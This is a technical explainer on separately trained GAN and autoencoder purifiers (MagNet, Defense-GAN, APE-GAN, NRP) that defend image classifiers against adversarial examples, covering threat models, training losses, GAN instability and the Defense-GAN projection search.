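# Separate GAN purifiers as a defence against adversarial examples, and why two-stage training is hard to use in practice

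## What a purifier does and what the two training stages are

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Adversarial purification is a family of defences that put a second network or procedure, the purifier, in front of the classifier to remove the alteration. The first purifiers, in 2017 and 2018, were mostly autoencoders and generative adversarial networks (GANs), trained in a separate stage from the classifier.

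*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) tested a purifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images, using a classifier that labels 92% of the test images correctly. The attacks could change each colour value in an image by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A person can barely see a change that small, but it can be enough to make the classifier's label wrong. The purifier went through each attacked image value by value and replaced each one with the most probable value close by, according to a model of what CIFAR-10 images normally look like. The same classifier, without any retraining or modification, could then usually label the cleaned images correctly. Across the test images, accuracy on the strongest attack rose from 32% to 70%.

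### What the attacker may change and what the attacker knows

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported hardly perceptible changes of this kind, and found that the same change could also fool a second network trained on different images. The usual definition, which *DBLP* (2025) states compactly, has two conditions. For an image $x$ with true label $y$ and a classifier $f$, an altered image $x'$ is adversarial if

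$$f(x') \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon .$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and interpreting it requires knowing the norm used to measure the distance. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 values, and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 (with colours rescaled to run from 0 to 1) lets the attacker change every value by up to that amount. Changing them all by the full 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.74, so budgets in the two norms cannot be compared directly.

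*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses only a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. Suppose the model multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight of average size $m$ and adds up the results. An attacker who shifts every input by $\varepsilon$, in the direction of its weight's sign, moves the total by $\varepsilon m n$. The effect on the output grows with $n$ even though no input changes by more than $\varepsilon$, so it can be large for images, which have many inputs.

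Four attacks turn up again and again in tests of purifiers:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper, takes one step of size $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the classifier's loss: $x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x), y))$.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats that step many times at a smaller size and, after each one, moves the image back inside the budget if it has left it.
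- The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), searches for the smallest change that still produces a wrong label.
- AutoAttack, from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), runs four attacks with no settings to tune and counts the worst result for each image.

The benchmark datasets differ greatly in difficulty. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Fashion-MNIST has the same size and format but shows clothing. SVHN consists of colour photographs of house numbers. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet is by far the hardest of the five, with more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

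Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the system labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that one can never be certain that a given attack has found the most damaging change available. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and a better attack can lower it.

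The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attackers into three kinds. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system. NIST classes adaptive attacks, which are designed against a specific defence, as white-box. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. A grey-box attacker falls in between and might, for instance, know a network's architecture but not its parameters.

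Papers on purifiers use these terms less consistently. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) assumes that the attacker always knows the classifier, so its three terms describe only what the attacker knows about the defence. Its grey-box attacker knows everything about the defence except its parameters, and its black-box attacker lacks that knowledge. In *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018), a black-box attacker has access to neither the classifier nor the purifier, and must train a substitute classifier, create adversarial examples against it, and rely on them also working against the defended classifier. *PurSAMERE* (2026) tests an attacker that has the classifier but not the purifier, which is a grey-box attack under NIST's definitions and a black-box attack under *MagNet*'s.

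### Retraining the classifier or cleaning its input

The main alternative to purification is adversarial training, which changes the classifier itself. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the classifier's parameters, $L$ its loss, and $S$ the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all those within an $\ell_\infty$ budget. The inner maximum is an attack that finds the permitted change that most increases the current classifier's loss. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the parameters to keep the loss under these changes low on average over the data. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so in practice PGD or a similar attack approximates it.

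A purifier leaves $\theta$ alone. It is a function $g$ from images to images, and the defended system computes $f(g(x))$. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, state the aim as

$$f(g(x+\delta)) = f(x),$$

and add that $g(x+\delta)$ need not equal $x$. The label has to survive, and the image may come out somewhat different. Other definitions ask for more. *DBLP*, for one, wants the purified image to lie close to the clean original as well.

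To a white-box attacker, the composition $f(g(x))$ is just another classifier. Meng and Chen acknowledged that an attacker who knows the parameters of their purifier can run existing attacks on the composite. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, therefore conclude that a test has to cover the whole procedure, including the purifier.

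### The assumption that attacked images can be moved back

A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and almost every point in that space looks like static. Pictures of ships and frogs occupy a thin part of it, which researchers call the manifold of natural images. Purifiers rely on the assumption, stated most plainly by Meng and Chen, that natural images lie on this manifold and adversarial ones lie off it with high probability. The classifier learned from images on the manifold and may behave badly a short distance away. If a purifier can move the attacked image back, the classifier again receives the kind of image it was trained on.

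Meng and Chen also wrote this idea into their definition of an adversarial example, which must be an input that does not occur naturally. They reasonably wanted to exclude ordinary test errors, but the definition assumes something that would be better tested by experiment.

Song and colleagues trained a PixelCNN on clean images only. A PixelCNN assigns a probability to any image by predicting each pixel from the ones before it. Adversarial images typically received probabilities several orders of magnitude lower than clean ones. Song and colleagues then ranked each test image's probability among those of the training images and used the rank to test statistically whether the image came from the same distribution. The test worked best on attacks that make larger changes, such as FGSM, but it also detected Carlini-Wagner examples.

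This is decent evidence, but it has two limits. First, random noise also pushed images into the improbable region but harmed accuracy much less, so leaving the manifold cannot fully explain the errors. Second, the attacks targeted only the classifier, which gave the attacker no reason to keep the image probable, as there would be if the attacker knew about a purifier.

The "moved back" half of the assumption is less well supported. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how purifiers respond to small changes in their input and found that they rarely restore the original. More often they smooth the perturbation or redirect it, so the classifier often receives an image that is neither the attacked one nor the clean one. That can be good enough for the weaker aim of Lin and colleagues, which concerns only the label. Other recent papers describe purifiers as projecting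 inputs back onto the manifold of clean data, including *Fragile by Design* (2025) and, in nearly the same words, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026).

### Autoencoders and GANs

An autoencoder is a network that learns to copy its input to its output by way of an internal representation, usually a simpler one. An encoder $e$ turns the image into that representation and a decoder $d$ turns the representation back into an image. Training minimises the average squared difference between the two images:

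$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|x_i - d(e(x_i))\|_2^2 .$$

The network is trained only on natural images, so it becomes good at reproducing them. The hope is that it will not reproduce the fine pattern an attacker adds. The autoencoder is a fast purifier because $g(x) = d(e(x))$ takes one pass through the network.

A GAN consists of two networks. The generator $G$ turns a vector of random numbers $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, train them against each other on one formula:

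$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

The first term is high when the discriminator gives real images a high probability of being real. The second is high when it gives generated images a low one. Updates to the discriminator raise the sum. Updates to the generator lower it, which they can do only through the second term, by making images that the discriminator takes for real. The paper compares the pair to counterfeiters and police. Training alternates, with one or more steps for the discriminator and then one for the generator. (The word "adversarial" here refers to the contest between the two networks. It has nothing to do with adversarial examples.)

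In theory, if the networks have unlimited capacity and the discriminator reaches its best response at each step, the generator eventually reproduces the data distribution exactly and the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every image. But the same paper warned that a generator trained too long without updates to the discriminator will map many different $z$ to the same image. This is called mode collapse, and it is a serious defect in a purifier, which cannot return a clean version of an image that its generator cannot produce.

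A purifier also has to take an image as input, whereas a GAN's generator takes random numbers. Defense-GAN handles this by projection, searching for the random numbers $z$ whose generated image is closest to the input image. APE-GAN, a 2017 design, feeds the attacked image directly into its generator.

### Training in two stages

In two-stage training, the defender trains the classifier and the purifier separately and then joins them. The classifier learns from labelled images with a classification loss, while the purifier learns from images, usually without labels, with a reconstruction loss or a GAN loss. Neither loss contains $f(g(x))$, the output of the combined system.

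One could train for that directly. Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, write down the objective for a classifier with any kind of preprocessor in front of it. With $\theta$ for the classifier's parameters, $\phi$ for the purifier's and $B(x)$ for the set of images that an attacker could make from $x$, it reads

$$\min_{\theta,\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} L\big(f_\theta(g_\phi(x')), y\big)\Big].$$

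This is joint training against the worst attack on the pair. Two-stage training gives up joint training to solve two easier problems instead, which has advantages.

A purifier of this kind is an add-on that leaves the classifier unchanged. Meng and Chen complain that defences which change and retrain the classifier add engineering work, and an owner may not want to change a model already in service. Yoon and colleagues note that such a purifier is also less likely than adversarial training to lower accuracy on clean inputs.

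The defender also doesn't have to guess the attack. Adversarial training needs adversarial examples, and *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reports that most versions defend only against the specific attack they were trained with. A purifier trained only on clean images isn't biased towards a particular attack. APE-GAN is an exception among purifiers, since its training uses attacked images. Because the purifier's training doesn't use the classifier, one purifier may work for several classifiers if they all take the same kind of image.

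Samangouei and colleagues made most of these claims for Defense-GAN, but said retraining the classifier should be unnecessary if the GAN is representative enough. This is based on a theoretical result that, given enough capacity and training that converges, the average distance between a natural image and the nearest image the generator can produce shrinks to zero. The reconstruction gap, which is the difference between a clean image and the purifier's version of it, would then vanish, and adding the purifier would not reduce accuracy on clean images. A real GAN leaves a gap, so a classifier trained on original images has to work with the purifier's altered versions.

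### From GANs to diffusion and one-pass purifiers

MagNet, which uses autoencoders, appeared in 2017 along with APE-GAN and PixelDefend, and Defense-GAN followed in 2018. The next important change was DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022. It uses a diffusion model, a generative model that removes noise from an image in many small steps. They named mode collapse in GANs as one of the usual explanations for why earlier purifiers performed worse than adversarial training.

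Many small steps take time, so later designs try to use fewer. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) purifies in a single step, and *DBLP* also distils a diffusion model into a faster one. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) drops diffusion and returns to a form of autoencoder. More recently, *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) tests diffusion purifiers on the kind of web-shop pages that AI agents read.

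The accuracy figures for GAN purifiers are too outdated to be a starting point for choosing a defence in 2026, but the practical problems those systems exposed are still relevant. Many of these problems come from placing a separately trained network in front of a classifier, so a diffusion model used in the same way can have them too.

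## Training the purifier

The first step in building a purifier is to choose its training images and loss function. Training on clean images alone is simplest and keeps the purifier independent of any attack. Training on attacked images exposes the purifier to the kind of input it is meant to clean, but requires choosing an attack. Of the four designs below, which date from 2017 to 2020, MagNet and Defense-GAN use only clean images, while APE-GAN and the later NRP use attacked ones.

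### MagNet: autoencoders with detectors in front

MagNet's autoencoder learns to copy clean images. Meng and Chen placed one or more detectors in front of it to reject images that look too far from the manifold of natural images, because the autoencoder may be unable to repair them and an ordinary classifier cannot reject them.

The simpler kind of detector measures the reconstruction error $\|x - d(e(x))\|$, since an autoencoder should copy familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The defender needs only clean images to set the threshold, which is chosen to keep the false-alarm rate on a validation set within a tolerable limit. For MNIST, Meng and Chen let each detector reject at most 0.1% of clean images.

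This detector misses attacked images that the autoencoder copies well. For CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen therefore added detectors that run the classifier on both the image and the autoencoder's copy, then compare the two sets of output probabilities. The autoencoder barely changes a clean image, so the probabilities should barely change either. The detectors measure the change with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A very confident classifier gives its top class a probability close to 1 both times, which hides the difference. Meng and Chen therefore divided the classifier's raw scores by 10 in one detector and by 40 in another before converting them to probabilities.

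Meng and Chen's purifier is easy to train. They used 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and 400 epochs, and said they tuned the networks only enough to make them work. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder has three small convolutional layers with about 250 parameters. Its inner layers hold as many values as the image, so it could learn to copy its input almost exactly, including any adversarial perturbation. This is presumably why they added weak random noise to the training images and trained the autoencoder to return the original images.

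MagNet's full defence lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. Much of the CIFAR-10 loss probably comes from the detectors, which were allowed false-alarm rates of 0.5%, 1% and 1%, since a rejected clean image counts as an error. A rejected attacked image counts as a success, which is how MagNet could score 99.9% on some FGSM examples with a classifier that gets only 90.6% of clean images right. MagNet's figures therefore can't be compared directly with those of purifiers that have no detector.

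Meng and Chen also trained groups of autoencoders to differ from one another, so that the system could pick one at random for each input and an attacker wouldn't know which to target. For $n$ autoencoders $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and the mean squared error MSE, the loss is

$$L(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{MSE}\big(x, a_i(x)\big) - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{MSE}\Big(a_i(x), \tfrac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j(x)\Big).$$

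The first sum rewards accurate copies. The second rewards each autoencoder for departing from the group's average copy, so a larger $\alpha$ makes the copies more varied but less accurate. Eight autoencoders were trained separately for 3 epochs and then together for 10 more with $\alpha = 0.2$. With any one of them placed before the classifier, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 89%.

Squared error weights all pixels equally and doesn't depend on the label. In a 28 by 28 MNIST image of a 9, erasing ten white pixels at the top of the loop adds 10 to the total squared error and may make the digit look like a 4. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.12 adds about 11.3, so the autoencoder's loss is higher even though the 9 is still legible.

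### Defense-GAN: a generator that never sees the input

Samangouei and colleagues also trained only on clean images, but they trained a GAN, whose generator takes no image as input. Their method matches the generator's output to a particular image only at test time, through projection.

They used a Wasserstein GAN, or WGAN, which replaces the logarithms in the original GAN formula with plain scores:

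$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z}[D(G(z))].$$

The discriminator is trained to score real images higher on average than generated ones, by as wide a gap as possible, and the generator is trained to close the gap. If the score can't change too steeply between similar images, the largest achievable gap measures the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the generated images would have to move for their distribution to match the real one. To control the steepness, Samangouei and colleagues used WGAN-GP, a published method that penalises the discriminator when the length of its gradient differs from 1. They chose WGANs because the training is more stable.

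Samangouei and colleagues trained the GAN on 50,000 unlabelled images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with 10,000 more held back for validation. They also ran a test on faces using CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs. Training the GAN requires no knowledge of any attack, but they warned that the settings for the search at test time may be hard to tune without knowing the attack.

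The WGAN loss compares whole distributions, so it is low when generated images as a group resemble real images as a group. It has no term for how closely the generator can reproduce a particular image. It also doesn't use labels. Training mixes all ten digits together, and only the discriminator's ability to detect unusual images stops the generator from producing something halfway between a 4 and a 9.

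### APE-GAN: pairs of attacked and clean images

Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017), in *APE-GAN*, treated purification as image restoration and borrowed from work on sharpening low-resolution photographs. Training goes as follows:

1. Take a clean image $X$ and attack it with FGSM to get $X^{adv}$.
2. Feed $X^{adv}$ to the generator, which outputs a restored image $G(X^{adv})$.
3. Train the discriminator to tell restored images from clean originals.
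4. Train the generator on a weighted sum of its pixel error and the discriminator's verdict.

The generator's loss is

$$l = 0.7\, l_{mse} + 0.3\, l_{adv},$$

where, for an image $W$ pixels wide and $H$ pixels high,

$$l_{mse} = \frac{1}{WH}\sum_{i=1}^{W}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\big(X_{i,j} - G(X^{adv})_{i,j}\big)^2, \qquad l_{adv} = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[1 - \log D(G(X_n^{adv}))\big].$$

Minimising the pixel error moves every pixel towards its clean value, so each attacked image has its own target, which Defense-GAN's training lacks. The second term, summed over the $N$ images in a batch, falls as the discriminator gives restored images a higher probability of being real. Shen and colleagues give the discriminator's loss as $-\sum[\log D(X) + \log D(G(X^{adv}))]$, which is smallest when the discriminator classifies every image as real. But they also write that the discriminator should separate clean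 images from restored ones, so the second logarithm was almost certainly meant to be $\log(1 - D(G(X^{adv})))$.

Shen and colleagues used the full training sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and a random 50,000 images from ImageNet. Their method requires no knowledge of the classifier it will defend, but FGSM requires the true labels and the gradients of some classifier. The defender also has to choose a perturbation budget. They chose $\varepsilon = 0.3$ for MNIST, 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 8/255 for ImageNet.

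On clean images the purifier did little harm. The error rate rose from 0.8% to 1.2% on MNIST, from 9.9% to 10.3% on CIFAR-10, and from 22.9% to 24.0% on ImageNet. Its error rates under FGSM depended heavily on the budget:

| FGSM budget ε | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, APE-GAN | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, APE-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35.9% | 0.8% | 77.8% | 26.4% |
| 0.2 | 86.0% | 1.1% | 84.7% | 45.2% |
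| 0.3 | 96.3% | 2.8% | 86.3% | 55.9% |
| 0.4 | 98.0% | 21.0% | 87.2% | 63.4% |

On MNIST the purifier works well up to the budget it trained on, but above it the error rate jumps from 2.8% to 21.0%. On CIFAR-10 the error rate rises from 26.4% at the training budget to 63.4% above it. Some of the CIFAR-10 increase would happen with any purifier, because larger changes destroy more of the picture. That can't explain much of the jump on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. A change of 0.4 leaves those pixels on the correct side of middle grey, so rounding each pixel to black or white would restore most of the digit. The jump more likely happened because the generator had never trained on changes that large.

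On ImageNet, the error rate with a purifier trained at 8/255 rose only from 38.0% at 4/255 to 42.4% at 16/255. This is little evidence about how much the purifier depends on its training budget, because the larger budget barely made the attack stronger. The undefended classifier's error rate rose only from 72.2% to 74.8% over the same range.

Shen and colleagues also tried attacks other than FGSM, which changes nearly every pixel by a small amount. Two of these, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) and one version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, change a few pixels by a lot. On MNIST they left error rates of 38.6% and 27.0%, compared with 1.2% to 2.8% for the other five attacks, including FGSM. They also left the highest error rates on CIFAR-10. The pattern disappears on ImageNet, but there Shen and colleagues used different classifiers for different attacks, which makes the results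 hard to compare. The MNIST results suggest that a purifier trained on FGSM can handle other attacks that change images in a similar way, but does worse against attacks that change them differently.

A purifier can also increase the errors of a classifier that already handles an attack well. Against FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained classifier had an error rate of 12.2% alone and 23.7% with APE-GAN in front of it. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, however, APE-GAN lowered the error rate from 73.7% to 53.7%.

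All of these attacks targeted only the classifier. Carlini and Wagner (2017) soon defeated both MagNet and APE-GAN in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, using attacks that took the purifier into account.

### NRP: attacks that need no labels

*A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2020) trains its purifier on attacked images, as APE-GAN does, but uses a different attack. Its Neural Representation Purifier (NRP) relies on a third network, a VGG image classifier already trained on ImageNet, which stays fixed throughout. The method ignores the classifier's labels and measures how different two images are by comparing their activations, called features, at one inner layer.

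To make a training image, they add a little random noise to a clean photograph $x$. They then change the result step by step in whatever direction moves its VGG features furthest from those of $x$, and clip it after each step to keep it within the budget. (Without the initial noise the two images would be identical, and there would be no difference to enlarge.) The purifier $P$ receives the attacked image $x'$ and learns to undo the damage by minimising

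$$L_P = 0.005\,L_{adv} + 0.01\,L_{img} + L_{feat}.$$

Here $L_{feat}$ is the average absolute difference between the VGG features of $x$ and those of $P(x')$, $L_{img}$ is the pixel-level distance between the two images, and $L_{adv}$ comes from a discriminator that scores the cleaned image relative to real ones. Naseer and colleagues left out shortcut connections from the generator's input to its output because these could carry the attacker's pattern straight through, although such connections usually help in image restoration.

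They then removed or replaced one part at a time. Without the feature loss, the purifier didn't converge to anything meaningful, but removing the pixel loss weakened it only slightly. Replacing the relative GAN loss with an ordinary one made it less robust. Training on FGSM examples instead of feature attacks also made it less robust, and training on random noise was worse still. These last two results are better evidence that the training images matter than any comparison between whole systems, because the rest of the design stayed the same.

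A comparison between systems supports the same conclusion. Naseer and colleagues created attacks on a group of other classifiers and transferred them to a defended one. The strongest attack succeeded 74.5% of the time against APE-GAN and 31.9% of the time against NRP.

Training NRP took 25,000 photographs from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and four V100 graphics cards. The same purifier worked for classification, object detection and segmentation without retraining. On clean images, it lowered a classifier's accuracy from 97.8% to 95.6% and the usual precision score for object detection from 59.9 to 54.4.

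NRP trains its purifier without labels, but its loss relies on a VGG network that learned its features from more than a million labelled photographs. A defender working with ultrasound scans, for example, may have no equivalent. The loss also controls the image only as one VGG layer represents it. The defended classifier has different features, so it may still misclassify an image that VGG represents as nearly clean.

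### How GAN training goes wrong

Three of these four purifiers train two networks against each other, which works poorly when one gets too far ahead. A discriminator that is too strong confidently rejects every generated image, so the generator learns little about how to improve. If the discriminator is too weak, the generator gets a low loss even for poor images. Shen and colleagues found that their discriminator learned much faster than the generator, so they updated the generator twice in each round to keep the discriminator's loss from reaching zero. That ratio happened to work for their networks, but someone with a different classifier input size, dataset or architecture has to find it again.

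Training can also diverge. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, showed this on StackedMNIST, which combines three random digits into one colour image and so has 1,000 equally common types. Training diverged quickly even with a widely used safeguard, a penalty on the discriminator's gradient at real images, and changing the penalty's strength between 0.1 and 100 didn't help. Their explanation is that a powerful discriminator can satisfy the penalty on real images, which it may have memorised, while its gradients at generated images explode. Adding the same penalty at generated images made training stable.

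Mode collapse is harder to notice than divergence, because each generated image may look excellent, whereas a diverged purifier's output is visibly bad. Huang and colleagues trace mode collapse to the way the original loss treats real and generated images separately. The discriminator draws one boundary between the two groups, and the generator can lower its loss by moving its images just across that boundary at any point, without spreading them over the rest of the data. Huang and colleagues instead use a relativistic loss, in which the discriminator scores each generated image against a real one. This in effect puts a boundary near every real image, and the generator can't move its images across all of these boundaries by placing them in one spot.

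With both penalties in place, the original loss reached 693 of the 1,000 types and the relativistic loss reached all of them. In their comparison of published designs, DCGAN covered 99 types and WGAN-GP covered 959. Shen and colleagues built APE-GAN on DCGAN, and Samangouei and colleagues used WGAN-GP for Defense-GAN, but the counts don't carry over directly. APE-GAN's generator starts from the attacked image and is trained with a pixel error that keeps its output close to the clean image, so it is less able to leave out a type of image than a generator that starts from random numbers. Defense-GAN lacks this protection. On StackedMNIST, a generator that covers 959 types would have no image of the right type for about 4% of clean inputs.

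### What a missing mode does to a clean image

A small example is a classifier for the digits on a calculator display. Each digit has seven bars, which are either lit (1) or dark (0), so an image is seven numbers. Suppose the classifier labels all ten digits correctly, and the GAN has learned nine of them perfectly but never produces a 7.

A clean 7 now arrives. It has three lit bars, at the top, the upper right and the lower right. Projection replaces it with the closest digit that the generator can make. With the bars in the order top, upper right, lower right, bottom, lower left, upper left, middle, the nearest candidates are:

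$$7 = (1,1,1,0,0,0,0), \quad 1 = (0,1,1,0,0,0,0), \quad 3 = (1,1,1,1,0,0,1).$$

The squared distance from the 7 to the 1 is 1, because only the top bar differs. The squared distance to the 3 is 2, and every other available digit is at least 3 away. The purifier therefore returns a flawless 1, which the classifier correctly labels as a 1. The final label is wrong for the original input, even though the 7 was not attacked and the classifier would have labelled it correctly without the purifier.

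The usual training measures barely show the problem. The reconstruction gap is 0 for nine digits and 1 for the tenth, so the average squared gap is only 0.1, and every generated image looks perfect. But clean accuracy has fallen from 100% to 90%, and robust accuracy can't be any higher, since an attacker can leave the 7s unchanged. A MagNet-style detector with a threshold below 1 would reject the 7 instead of mislabelling it, which is safer but still leaves the image unclassified.

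In real data, the missing mode is more likely to be a style within a class, such as 7s with a bar through the stem, than a whole class. Even accuracy by class can then look fine, so the defender would have to check the individual clean images with the largest gaps and those whose label changes after purification.

### Whether the generator can recover clean images

The theoretical result that Samangouei and colleagues relied on would rule out such a problem, because it has the reconstruction gap shrink to zero. With $G_t$ for the generator after $t$ steps of training, it reads

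$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\min_z \|G_t(z) - x\|_2\Big] \longrightarrow 0.$$

If so, a classifier trained on original images should do as well as one trained on the generator's reconstructions.

The result assumes enough capacity and training that converges. Samangouei and colleagues prove that the real distribution is the optimum of the WGAN game, but training may never reach that optimum. Defense-GAN is trained with WGAN-GP, and Huang and colleagues explain that the WGAN-GP penalty pushes the discriminator's gradient towards 1 even when the generator is already perfect. The discriminator then keeps pushing the generator away from the solution, which earlier theoretical work had shown can prevent convergence.

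The formula also uses the best $z$ that exists, but a real purifier has to search for $z$ and may not find the best one.

Defense-GAN's own results allow a rough check of the prediction. With no attack and the longest search that Samangouei and colleagues tried, the classifier trained on originals reached about 99.7% on MNIST and the one trained on reconstructions about 99.6%. On Fashion-MNIST they reached 91.3% and 96.4%. The prediction holds for digits but already fails for small grey pictures of clothing. Samangouei and colleagues warned in closing that GANs were still challenging to train, and that Defense-GAN would do worse on both clean and attacked images if its GAN was badly trained or tuned.

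Even if a purifier recovered clean images perfectly, it might not remove the noise from attacked ones. Samangouei and colleagues only hypothesise that the generator will not reproduce the attacker's noise, because the noise follows a different distribution from the training images. A more capable generator is more likely to recover clean images, but it may also reproduce more of the noise.

### Small and unusual datasets

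Each of the four designs used at least 25,000 images to train its purifier, and the one that used the fewest also relied on a feature network trained on ImageNet. Many people who want a robust classifier have far less data. Gai, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *OTAD*, give the example of single-cell gene expression datasets, which record how active each gene is in individual cells. These can be small, with missing values and their own kinds of noise. Gai and colleagues argue that an effective generative model can be hard to train on them, so purification may not work as a general method. They make this point in passing, without an experiment, and it favours their own defence, which has no purifier. It is still plausible, because with few examples the discriminator can memorise the real data, which Huang and colleagues blame for exploding gradients.

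Naseer and colleagues trained NRP on MS-COCO and then used it to protect ImageNet classifiers. A defender with 500 photographs of machine parts might partly make up for the lack of data by using a purifier trained on a larger set of photographs. Gene expression has no obvious large, related dataset that could be used this way. A very small autoencoder like MagNet's may be easier to train on limited data than a GAN, but it learns less about what clean data look like.

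### GAN training since 2025

GANs have become much easier to train since Samangouei and colleagues wrote their warning. R3GAN, which Huang and colleagues built around their loss, works without most of the special tricks that earlier GANs needed, and it generates all 1,000 types of image in StackedMNIST. Its recall, which is roughly the share of real images that have generated images close by, was 0.59 on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. Recall was about 0.63 for many diffusion models and 0.48 for BigGAN-deep, an older GAN.

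Recall matters more for a purifier than the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), the score most GAN papers lead with, because a purifier has to reproduce whatever image it receives. FID compares the overall statistics of real and generated images, and lower is better. On CIFAR-10, an earlier GAN, StyleGAN-XL, had a slightly better FID than R3GAN (1.85 against 1.96) but a clearly worse recall (0.47 against 0.57). R3GAN therefore looks like the better choice for a purifier, though one might choose StyleGAN-XL for making attractive pictures.

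Larger GANs are also harder to train. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, found that training often diverged when they enlarged the networks without changing the settings. At the same learning rate, a wider network changes its output more at each step, so they reduced the rate in inverse proportion to the width. They also found that the generator's early layers contributed almost nothing, and corrected this by training intermediate outputs against noisy versions of real images. With these changes, training worked from their smallest model to their largest, which reached an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels in 60 epochs. The best earlier one-step diffusion-type model in their comparison had reached 3.43 in 240 epochs.

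Li, You and Huang (2026), in *ROAD*, trained a one-step text-to-image generator with an adversarial loss alone, which required several safeguards. Training collapsed when the discriminator included a plain Transformer, until they limited how much the Transformer's output could change in response to small changes in its input. In long runs, the images improved quickly and then slowly got worse. Li and colleagues traced this to a fixed random mixing of image features inside the discriminator, to which the generator and discriminator had both adapted too closely. Redrawing the mixing every 5,000 steps prevented the decline. While the images were getting worse, the discriminator still separated real from generated images by a large, steady margin, so a defender who watched only that margin would have kept training. Measuring reconstructions and clean accuracy on held-out images is a safer way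 to choose when to stop.

These papers weaken the old objection that GANs are too unstable to rely on, but they are about generating images, and purification has slightly different requirements. Huang and colleagues caution that R3GAN lacks features for easy inversion. Inversion means finding the $z$ that reproduces a given image, and Defense-GAN has to do this for every input. The ImageNet generator of Hyun and colleagues takes a class label along with its random numbers, so a purifier built on it would need to guess the label before cleaning the image, or try all 1,000. Li and colleagues start from a pretrained diffusion model, which a defender could use as a purifier without training a GAN.

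## Cleaning an image at test time

After training, the purifier has to clean every image before it reaches the classifier. MagNet and APE-GAN do this in one forward pass, whereas Defense-GAN runs a separate search for every image. At the Defense-GAN paper's usual settings, each search runs the generator forward and backward 2,000 times.

The extra work may help keep traces of the attack out of the classifier's input. A one-pass purifier computes its output directly from the attacked pixels, so traces of them can remain. Defense-GAN's classifier receives only images that the generator made from random numbers, and the attacked image can influence only which one the classifier receives.

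### The search in Defense-GAN

The projection of an input image $x$ is $G(z^*)$, where

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 .$$

No formula gives the answer for a deep generator, so Samangouei and colleagues approximate it with gradient descent:

1. Draw $R$ random vectors $z$ as starting points.
2. Generate an image from each one and measure its squared distance from $x$, added up over all pixels.
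3. Compute how this distance changes with $z$, and move each $z$ a small step in the direction that reduces it: $z \leftarrow z - \eta \nabla_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2$. The generator's own parameters stay fixed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each starting point has had $L$ updates.
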